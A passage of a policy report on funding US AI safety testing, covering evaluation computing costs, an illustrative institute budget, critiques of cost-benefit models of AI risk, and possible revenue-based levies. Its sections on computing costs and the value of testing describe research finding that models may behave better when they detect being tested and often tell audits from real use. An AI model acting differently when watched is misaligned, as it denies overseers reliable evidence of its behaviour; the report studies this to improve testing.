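| Limited CAISI | $26 million | Institute for Progress, advocate |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | White House |
| Fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | Institute for Progress, advocate |
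| Obernolte's estimate | about $100 million | Sponsor of the bill |
| CAISI+, without set-up | $67–155 million | Federation of American Scientists, advocate |

### What single studies spend on computing

An outside tester can usually pay for a model's answers as any other customer does. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text that is typically a little shorter than a word. If the tester measures the model at several stages of its training, the bill is roughly

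cost = tasks × attempts × stages × tokens per answer × price per token

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check the formula. It examines whether a small open model, Qwen3-8B, really improves when it trains on its own answers. In each of the largest runs, the model attempted 1,163 mathematics problems 128 times each at each of four stages of training, producing about 595,000 answers. At about 1,360 tokens per answer and $0.60 per million tokens, that comes to about $490. The whole study took 48 runs and 3.44 million answers and cost $3,171, including training.

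Much of the study's value came from its cheapest parts. Checking for random variation and building the test sets together took 13% of the money, or about $400. Without this work, a tester could have reported changes that had not happened. When the researchers tested an untrained model twice with one attempt per problem, it appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and learned to solve six, although it had not changed.

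Frontier models cost far more to test. With a model priced 40 times higher per token, the $490 run would cost nearly $20,000, even if the answers were the same length.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with models of this kind in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They wanted to make tests harder for a model to recognise, since a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being watched. In their experiments, one AI system invents a situation and simulates the user and the surroundings for up to 30 turns, while the model being tested responds. Other models then score the transcript.

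The results for the paper's main method cost about $160,000 in computing. Producing the transcripts cost $91,000, having models compare them with records of real use cost $59,000, and a second round of scoring cost the rest. The paper's other method cost about $44,000, roughly three-quarters of it for scoring. Early versions and pilot runs that do not appear in the paper added at least $32,000. A budget that covers only running the tests would therefore leave out a large part of the cost.

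A basic audit of one situation cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the model. The more realistic version cost $19 to $34, because the software wrote and compared several drafts of every move. The team actually paid up to $79 an audit, because a flaw in their software made them miss the model developers' discounts for repeated text. The lower figures are what the audits would have cost with those discounts. The team has released the software for free and explained how other testers can avoid the extra charges.

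These figures record money spent, so they are firmer evidence than the institutional estimates, but they are mostly calculated at list prices, without the discounts large customers may get. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power for Ahlqvist and colleagues and employs one of them, so an independent auditor might not have been able to run the same study without a similar gift.

Some testers set a limit on spending in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, capped spending at $300 per problem in its FrontierMath Erdős test. With that cap, a suite of 500 problems would cost at most $150,000 for each model.

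None of these amounts includes salaries. If one CAISI employee costs $350,000 a year, Xu and colleagues' entire computing bill would pay for about two working days of that employee's time. The $200,000 that Ahlqvist and colleagues spent on both methods would pay for seven months, and nine people worked on their paper.

### Writing and repairing test tasks

Almost all the cost of a new task is paying the people who write and check it. An employee who costs $350,000 a year and works 46 weeks costs about $7,600 a week. If a hard task takes two weeks to write and one to check, it costs about $23,000, and a suite of 100 costs about $2.3 million. The three weeks is an assumption, and the actual time must vary enormously between a short chemistry question and a simulated company network for a model to attack.

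Running the same suite at Epoch's limit would cost $30,000 a model. It would have to be run on 76 models before the running costs matched the cost of writing it. If ten auditors each wrote their own suite to test the same abilities, together they would spend over $20 million more than if they shared one.

Testers can save money by reusing old questions. Xu and colleagues selected their 1,163 problems from about 11,000 existing ones, and spent a total of $61 on computing to build test sets and profile models. They could reuse problems because they were comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. Old published questions are much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what a new model can do, because the model may have been trained on them.

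Tasks also need maintenance. Ahlqvist and colleagues left out 32 of their 181 ready-made situations, mostly because they did not suit the method or the models refused to take part. They also scored 65 transcripts by hand to check that the automatic scoring agreed with human judgement. If 20 tasks in a 100-task suite each needed a week of repair every year, the repairs would cost about $150,000 a year.

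### Cheaper performance, dearer tests

Although AI prices have fallen quickly, Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier benchmarks is getting more expensive. They also found that a given level of performance gets cheaper each year. For example, a small, cheap model can now pass a school mathematics test that once needed the best model available. But testers of frontier models always want the newest system and the hardest tasks.

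New models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can work on tasks that take hundreds of steps. If the price per token halves but the model uses eight times as many tokens per task, the cost of the test quadruples. Testers also have more work to do. The Institute for Progress points out that performance increasingly depends on the software around a model, so evaluators must try several arrangements of that software and then read hundreds of pages of output. The realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues cost 18 to 29 times as much as the basic ones, and the models could still usually tell the realistic audits from real use.

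Whether an institute's budget needs to grow depends on what it tests. An institute that checks whether small open models have reached a known danger level can expect to do more each year with the same money. One that examines the latest frontier systems may need more money just to test the same number of models. Using AI systems to write tasks and read transcripts could reduce staff costs, but it would add to the computing bill, as automatic scoring already does.

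### An illustrative annual budget

The table below combines the unit costs into an illustrative budget for a hypothetical centre that only tests models. The centre tests 20 frontier models a year and replaces 500 hard tasks. The quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic behaviour audits | 20 models × 150 situations × 6 repeats × $34, plus two-thirds for scoring | $1.0 million |
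| Hard capability tasks | 20 models × 500 tasks × $300 | $3.0 million |
| Research on methods | 10 studies × $200,000 | $2.0 million |
| Pilot runs and mistakes | 20% of the computing above | $1.2 million |
| Writing and checking tasks | 500 tasks × 3 weeks × $7,600 | $11.4 million |
| Running tests and reading results | 30 staff × $350,000 | $10.5 million |
| Management and support | 8 staff × $350,000 | $2.8 million |
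| Total without a secure site | | $31.9 million |
| Secure site, spread over ten years | $155–275 million ÷ 10 | $15.5–27.5 million |
| Total with a secure site | | about $47–59 million |

Without the secure site, the centre costs about twice CAISI's 2026 budget and slightly more than the White House requested for 2027. Its computing costs $7.2 million, close to the $5.7 million implied by the Institute for Progress estimate. The two budgets differ mainly because the imaginary centre employs about 70 people and the fully equipped CAISI about 185, many of whom would work on standards, foreign AI programmes and relations with industry. A government that wanted only shared testing could reasonably spend much less than $84 million, unless it also wanted a secure site.

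The budget for the secure site is the least reliable part of the cost estimate. It relies on one advocate's figure and leaves out guards, electricity and replacement processors. The site would also have to be funded in full, because a partly secured building would not protect what is inside.

The rest of the cost depends mostly on how long a new task takes and, even more, on the price of running hard tasks. Without the secure site, the total falls to about $24 million if a new task takes one week instead of three, and rises to about $43 million if it takes six. If running a hard task costs $3,000 instead of $300, which is possible if models work for days on each one, the same centre would cost about $64 million a year with no extra staff.

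## How much spending does cost-benefit analysis support?

An institute's costs show how much money a given amount of testing requires. To judge whether the testing is worth that money, cost-benefit analysis starts with the harm the spending might prevent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this method to the chance that AI kills everyone. Its estimates reach several percent of GDP, far more than any institute has asked for, but they cover every way of reducing the risk, including shared infrastructure.

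### The rule for the best share

In Jones's model, each person divides an income y between consumption c and mitigation x, which is spending that lowers the chance of catastrophe. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, the catastrophe either happens or does not. Its probability δ(x) falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V, and a discount factor β reduces V slightly because it lies in the future. Each person chooses x to maximise

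u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. At the best x, the last dollar of mitigation adds as much through a better chance of survival as it takes away in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of catastrophe at the chosen level of spending. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, and consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so the ratio is about 180.

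For a low case, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. That effectiveness is modest, since 1% more spending would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8%. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft, but had changed the phrase to "could be optimal" by March.

The March wording is safer, because the answer is only as reliable as the least reliable of the three numbers. Agencies have used the value of life for decades. Jones can at least cite a survey for the risk, in which the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Nobody has measured the effectiveness. If it is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the share falls to 0.18%.

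Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid infection. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid death. But in the pandemic they knew that staying at home reduced infection, and no one knows as well what reduces the risk from AI.

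### What the simulations found

To go beyond the low case, Jones has to say how quickly risk falls as spending rises. He assumes a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any mitigation is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. The parameter α sets how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. Jones chooses α by asking how much of that risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, half of that is removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

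With these numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3%. Making mitigation more effective also lowers it, to 12.5%, because the country can then buy most of the available safety for less. It nearly doubles, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0–2% for the initial risk. The average best share was 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1%, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best share falls to zero if either the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending is cut to a fifth, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

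The 65.1% depends on ranges that Jones chose without data on effectiveness, so it is not the probability that a country should spend 1% of GDP. Fewer than 2% of the simulations gave a spending share above zero but below 1% of GDP. The model therefore tends to support either a vast programme or none, and it is of little use for judging budgets the size of an institute's.

### Ten years of cost

The large shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of $56,000, or about $8,800, every year for ten years, for a total of about $88,000. The spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000, less than half of what it costs.

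The cause appears to be a mismatch in units of time. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption but compares this figure with income over a ten-year period. A life is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption, so the calculation includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones does spread the cost in his introduction, where a person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk pays 5–10% of income a year over 10 to 20 years. He does not do so for the 1.8% figure or the main model's results.

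The table compares the published shares with those that the same equations give when the cost covers all ten years.

| Case | Jones's best share of GDP | Best share with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| More effective mitigation | 12.5% | 0, but only just |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |

In the corrected main case, the first dollar of mitigation returns about 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The shares of 8.3% and 15.8%, which Jones reports for risks of 0.5% and 1%, are instead correct for risks of 5% and 10%, so they still apply for someone who accepts the median answers in the survey of AI researchers. In a rough calculation with Jones's ranges, the best share is above zero in about 15% of the simulations, down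 from 67%.

The low case still supports some spending, but less. An effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of $10 million per life justify spending $1,000 per person in total, or about 0.18% of consumption a year for ten years. The low case supports this because it assumes the effectiveness directly, whereas the curve in the main case implies an effectiveness of only about 0.006 for a budget that small.

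### A cross-check from computer security

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied the similar problem of how much a company should spend to protect its data. Without that spending, the company's expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage. Spending lowers the probability, with diminishing returns. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to that probability, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

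Jones's curve obeys the same limit if each dollar of lost consumption hurts equally. Let r be the return on the first dollar. When r is above 1, the best budget as a fraction of the removable expected loss is

ln(r)/r

This fraction peaks at 37% when r is about 2.7. Above that point, spending is still worthwhile, but the best budget shrinks as effectiveness rises. If the first dollar returns $100, the best budget is only about 5% of the removable loss, because that amount removes nearly all of the danger.

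In Jones's main case, the removable risk is 0.5%, and removing it is worth $50,000 per person. The Gordon–Loeb limit is then about $18,000 per person over ten years, or 3.3% of consumption a year. The published figure of 15.8% is nearly five times as high, which is further evidence of a units error.

The limit may not carry over to AI. With other curves, the best budget can exceed it, especially where protection works only when it is complete. If a $90 barrier prevents an expected loss of $100 and half a barrier prevents nothing, the best budget is 90% of the loss. A secure site for model weights is rather like that barrier. Gordon and Loeb also had in mind a company that knows roughly what a breach would cost, will survive it, and counts only its own losses. A government has to include harm to others and would reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster from which nobody recovers. Even where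 the limit applies, it is only a maximum, so it doesn't justify spending as much as 37% of the expected loss.

### When AI also brings wealth

Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive and considers only how to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider whether to build it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They imagine AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. If its goals match human interests, the economy could grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, a rate they put at 20–30% a year. If the goals do not match, the AI takes control of the main decisions, and people die out immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner ask how much of this risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for the growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk.

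The amount of spending that cost-benefit analysis supports depends on how much satisfaction extreme wealth can bring. In the model's main case, satisfaction has an upper limit, and the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build the AI. Without an upper limit, the gain from enormous wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a considerable amount for safety.

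Jones's figures illustrate why the limit matters. If 40 remaining years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. With the satisfaction curve Jones uses, which has a limit, infinite wealth would raise this value only to 5.5, and a planner would accept at most an 18% chance of extinction in exchange for that wealth. With a logarithmic curve, which has no limit, a thousandfold increase in consumption would raise the value to about 11.4, and the planner would accept a risk of up to about 60%. Both curves are common in economics, and no one can observe how a person would value a thousand times today's income.

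Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety. Their result, reached by a different method, supports Jones's case for spending more, but it is weak evidence about how much to spend. The amount a planner would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on the budget, and the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. Both analyses get large numbers because they place a high value on human life, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they relied on separate evidence.

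Growiec and Prettner's scenarios also fit shared infrastructure imperfectly because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the total risk. Today's evaluation suites are most useful for misuse, since a tester can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Tests for hidden goals are harder to trust because models can often detect that they are being tested, as Ahlqvist and colleagues found.

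### From all mitigation to one institute

With about 340 million Americans and GDP of $85,000 a person, 1.8% of GDP is about $520 billion a year. The corrected low case, $1,000 a person over ten years, is $34 billion a year. For comparison, the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on all non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year and $32 billion for the next.

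| Amount | A year | Multiple of an $84 million institute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's main case, as published | $4.6 trillion | 54,000 |
| Jones's low case, as published | $520 billion | 6,200 |
| Low case, spread over ten years | $34 billion | 400 |
| Federal non-defence AI research | $3.3 billion | 39 |
| Fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | 1 |

Mitigation in Jones's model is anything that lowers the risk, which could include research on new ways to build AI, defences against engineered diseases, protection of model weights, and income lost by releasing systems more slowly. The model has one curve for all of these together, so it does not show how much should go to each. The right share for evaluation suites could be a tenth of the total or a ten-thousandth, so the gap should not be read as the amount by which testing is underfunded.

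Testing could not make good use of $34 billion. At $350,000 per employee, that would pay for about 97,000 people. Experts who can write hard tests are already scarce, so spending on that scale would mostly raise their pay.

Testing also differs from a vaccine or a flood wall in that it does not reduce harm by itself. Somebody has to act on the result by fixing the model, delaying its release or warning the likely victims. The effectiveness of a testing budget therefore depends on whether other people can and will act, and the same $84 million might achieve a great deal under one government and nothing under another.

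### How little an institute has to achieve

Supporters of more spending can reasonably reply that a small budget needs only a small effect to justify it. A break-even analysis finds the minimum effectiveness a programme needs to pay for itself, which avoids having to guess how effective it will be. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies this method to a large national research programme under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

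At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1% risk that they all die is an expected loss of $34 trillion. An institute that costs $84 million a year, or $840 million over ten years, breaks even if it lowers that risk by one part in 40,000, from 1% to 0.999975%. If the risk is only one in 10,000, the institute has to lower it by one part in 400 to break even.

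Suppose the institute has a 1% chance of finding the decisive danger when the developer would have missed it, somebody acts on the finding one time in ten, and the action works one time in ten. The institute then lowers the risk by one part in 10,000, four times the reduction it needs. These chances are invented but not obviously optimistic.

This calculation is consistent with the zeros in the corrected table. Jones's main case assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, and that the first dollar is no more effective than that rate implies. An institute's money has to be about two and a half times as effective as that. A few well-chosen tests would probably do more per dollar than the average for a programme costing trillions, if they have any effect at all.

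People who doubt that AI could cause extinction can still estimate the benefits of funding from ordinary accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become regular and cites scenarios that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. The scenarios rest on analogies with cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. An institute that costs $84 million a year would roughly cover its cost by preventing one $1 billion incident every 12 years. However, Jackson prioritizes resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from such incidents, so a government persuaded by this argument might spend the money on emergency planning instead.

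That choice exposes a weakness in the break-even argument. Lowering the risk by one part in 40,000 is such a small effect that advocates of hundreds of programmes could claim to achieve it, and a government cannot fund them all. It needs to know which programmes do the most per dollar, but the break-even calculation does not rank them. The calculation also does not show when to stop increasing a programme's funding. Even if an institute's first $84 million is easily justified, a second $84 million has to lower the risk by another part in 40,000, which may be harder because the best tests may already exist.

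More seriously, the effect could be negative. A flawed test might clear a dangerous system and encourage people to trust it, and some safety work makes AI more capable. Nobody could detect a change of one part in 40,000 in either direction, so the case for the institute rests on a judgement that good testing helps more often than it misleads. That judgement is reasonable for tests of specific dangers that outsiders can check, but harder to defend when the results stay secret.

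The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the American institute now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics feared that the government might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the White House connection might bring the centre more money. But in the break-even calculation, a larger budget is worth having only if people outside the centre can learn what it finds or the government acts on the findings itself.

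## What would a fixed share of AI sector output be measured on, and who would pay it?

A fixed-share rule sets the budget for shared safety infrastructure at the same percentage of some quantity every year:

budget = share × base

A 0.1% share of $100 billion in AI sales gives a budget of $100 million. When sales double, so does the budget, and if the law makes the payment automatic, nobody has to vote on the amount again. This automatic growth is the rule's main attraction, because CAISI received $10 million in each of three years while the industry it tests grew many times over.

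How the budget is calculated and who pays for it are separate choices. A government could base the budget on AI companies' revenue and still fund it from general taxation. It could also set the budget some other way and charge the companies for it.

### Proposals for a share

Nobody appears to have proposed a public safety budget set at a constant percentage of AI revenue or output. The nearest proposal is from Koivula and Tlaie, who want AI companies to create a common fund. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (lasting assets such as data centres and processors). At 2025 spending levels, each of the top companies would have owed about $10–50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The comparison suggests that the amount is normal, but they do not estimate how much testing it would buy.

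Other proposals apply much larger percentages to different quantities. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. A third of the $3.3 billion that the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 would be $1.1 billion. Much of that would go to research on making systems safe rather than to shared infrastructure.

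OpenAI made a pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to a fifth. The pledge was also weak from the start because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had obtained by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. Outsiders also had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

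### Revenue and profit

Revenue is the easiest base to understand. Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which is not a listed company, had about $10 billion, a figure that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to an unnamed person. At that pace, the two companies would together receive about $108 billion a year, and 0.1% of that is $108 million.

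News reports often give annualised revenue instead, which scales up recent sales to a full year. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of both September and November. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion gives a budget of $138 million with the first figure and $118 million with the second. The $20 million difference is twice CAISI's annual appropriation. A law would therefore have to use audited revenue for a completed year, even though the base would then be out of date.

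The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer paid $100 to use a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer would report $100 and the other $80, so a levy on revenue would charge the first developer 25% more.

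Companies with many products pose a larger problem. Google and Microsoft include AI in search engines and office software, so somebody has to decide how much of the price is for AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect companies taxed on their AI activities to relabel them as something else wherever they can. One of their remedies is to rely on a company's own marketing, so that a company that advertises an AI product cannot tell the tax office that it sells ordinary software.

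A share of profit would raise almost nothing at present. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic had returned to a loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so a levy on quarterly profits could have raised money from it in the spring but not in the summer.

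### Value added

Value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies, avoids counting the same dollar twice. If a customer pays a developer $100 and the developer pays a cloud company $60, their revenues add up to $160, although the customer spent only $100. The developer's value added is $40 and the cloud company's is $60, for a total of $100, if the cloud company buys nothing from other companies.

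According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists estimates the American AI sector's value added at about $250 billion in 2025, so a 0.1% share would be about $250 million. The estimate is preliminary, and the economists want statistical agencies to start publishing proper accounts for the sector. Until they do, a budget tied to value added would depend on which estimate the government adopted.

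Value added works badly as a basis for billing individual companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has far exceeded its revenue over the past three years, so its value added on the simple definition was negative. National accounts might treat some of that spending as investment, which would raise the figure.

The same economists also estimate output adjusted for quality, which counts a more capable model as more output even if it sells for the same price. They find that this measure grows about 27-fold a year, or 2,600%. It may track safety testers' concerns better than sales do, since falling prices can hide a large increase in what AI does. But a $250 million budget tied to it would grow to $6.75 billion in a year, more than testers could sensibly spend.

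### Computing expenditure and tokens

American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to the paper that Import AI summarises. A budget set at 0.1% of that spending would have grown from $37 million to $219 million in two years. Capital spending is a larger base. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. Tom's Hardware later reported $725 billion for the first four alone, 0.1% of which is $725 million. Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

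Capital spending far exceeds revenue partly because companies are building for sales they expect later. It also falls on different companies than revenue does. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic rents much of its computing power and has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google over seven to ten years. Under the rule that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, Amazon would owe money for the data centres, while Anthropic might owe little for using them. Adding rent to the base would make Anthropic owe more, but it would count the same processors twice.

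The last candidate is the number of tokens sold. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, admit that a token is not a standard unit. The same sentence produces a different number of tokens in different models and languages, so a fee per token would treat similar services differently. They would instead charge a percentage of the customer's bill, which is in practice a revenue tax on one kind of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens sold.

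They would also tax only final consumers, so companies that use AI to make other products would not pay. This exemption could remove most of the tax base, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and OpenAI's president says that most of his company's revenue comes from corporate customers too.

| Base | Latest figure | 0.1% of it | Who reports it | How a company could reduce it |
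|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $108 billion a year, at the third-quarter pace of 2026 | $108 million | The companies, but only Anthropic publicly | Bundle AI with other products |
| Value added of the American AI sector | About $250 billion in 2025 | $250 million | Economists, as an estimate | Buy more from affiliates abroad |
| American spending on AI computing | $219 billion in 2025 | $219 million | Economists, as an estimate | Move computing abroad |
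| Planned capital spending of four companies | $725 billion in 2026 | $725 million | The companies, with non-AI spending included | Rent instead of buying |
| Tokens sold | No official total | Unknown | Developers or cloud companies | Run models in-house |

A politician who promises "0.1% of AI" could therefore mean $108 million, based on the two developers' revenue, or $725 million, based on the four companies' capital spending. Starting from the amount is safer. A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million, which is 0.08% of that revenue or 0.01% of that capital spending. This is close to the £66 million a year that Mint's *AI oversight* reports for the British AISI.

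### What a boom does to the budget

Anthropic's published revenue shows how a fixed share behaves when an industry grows quickly. The first two quarterly figures for 2026 come from its half-year revenue of $16.29 billion and its third-quarter growth of about 47%.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $41,000 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $386,000 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.6 million |
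| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.8 billion | $4.8 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $11.5 billion | $11.5 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.95 billion | $17.0 million |

The contribution for 2023 would not have paid one tester for two months. Less than three years later, the company would have owed more in a single quarter than CAISI receives in a year. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the payment would have grown three and a half times, faster than any institute could hire good specialists.

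Most laws would use the previous year's revenue, because auditors have checked it. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17.6 billion in revenue in 2025, so a 0.1% share would have set the 2026 budget at $17.6 million. By the third quarter of 2026, their annualized revenue was about six times the 2025 total. The delay gives an institute time to plan, but makes its budget smallest relative to the industry in the years when new systems arrive fastest.

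Fast growth may not last. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's sales pace did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. An institute that had hired based on those projections would have had to cut its plans.

### What a crash does to it

Ramzanali thinks that investors may lose patience with companies that spend trillions of dollars while taking in tens of billions in revenue. When the dot-com bubble burst, the Nasdaq index lost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and about 4,800 of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. The gap between spending and revenue has narrowed since Ramzanali wrote in March 2026, because most of that year's sales growth came later, but it remains wide.

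If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by half from its third-quarter pace, a 0.1% share would yield $54 million instead of $108 million, leaving an institute with an $84 million budget $30 million short.

The need for testing would fall by much less. People would keep using models already released, and anyone with a copy of an open model could still run it. Ramzanali expects struggling companies to lay off workers and pause research, and they might well lay off safety staff too. A bankrupt developer might also sell its model weights to a buyer with weaker security.

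If the illustrative testing centre tested ten frontier models a year instead of 20, it would save about $2.4 million on computing. It would save another $5.3 million if half of the 30 people who run the tests also left. Together, these savings would cut its $31.9 million budget by only about a quarter, while its income would have halved.

Capital spending could fall even more sharply, since a company can stop building data centres while its customers keep paying for the existing ones. If a government's chosen share of capital spending raised $84 million and that spending then fell by 80%, the budget would drop to about $17 million.

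A government could soften these swings by basing the budget on average revenue over several years, but in a boom averaging makes the delay worse. Anthropic's average revenue for 2023 to 2025 was $1.7 billion, so it would have contributed $1.7 million in 2026. The institute could also save in good years. If it received $108 million and spent $84 million, the $24 million it saved would cover the shortfall in the crash for less than ten months. A guaranteed minimum budget would protect it better, but in practice taxpayers would have to provide the guarantee, because it has to come from outside the industry.

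A crash might also make computing power cheap. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. This would suit auditors, but the institute would still have to pay its staff.

### General taxation

Raising $84 million a year from general taxation works out to about 25 cents per American. General taxation needs no definition of an AI company, and its revenue does not depend on the industry's survival. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings cannot withhold its contribution, though it can lobby the politicians who set the budget.

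Critics of annual budgets usually object that they follow political priorities. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would give oversight a steadier source of money. But the sector's revenue has been volatile, so the tax would make the institute's funding depend on the market instead of Congress. The institute would receive the money only if the law reserved it for that purpose.

Fairness is also a concern, since the companies benefit from systems that can harm outsiders. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, while about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI replaces many workers, that revenue will shrink, which could be a serious problem for pensions and health care, but a government could still find $84 million.

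### A levy on developers

Under a levy, the companies pay a percentage of their revenue directly. Tax offices already know how to collect such payments. Faivre and Cen add that the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas other laws often need 60 of the 100 senators.

The levy would probably not change what companies do. At 0.1%, it adds two cents to a $20 subscription if the developer passes on the whole cost. Few companies would move abroad to avoid it. They would have more reason to avoid a badly designed threshold. If the levy applied to all the revenue of any developer with sales above $500 million, a company whose sales rose from $499 million to $501 million would go from owing nothing to owing $501,000. Charging only the revenue above $500 million would reduce its bill to $1,000 and remove the incentive to stay below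 the threshold.

A levy can also reach foreign companies if it applies where they sell. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones (ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*). The levy would fund culture, and in exchange developers would gain protection from lawsuits over training on material available online. Mistral would benefit from that protection, but the proposal still shows that a developer can support a levy when it gets something back.

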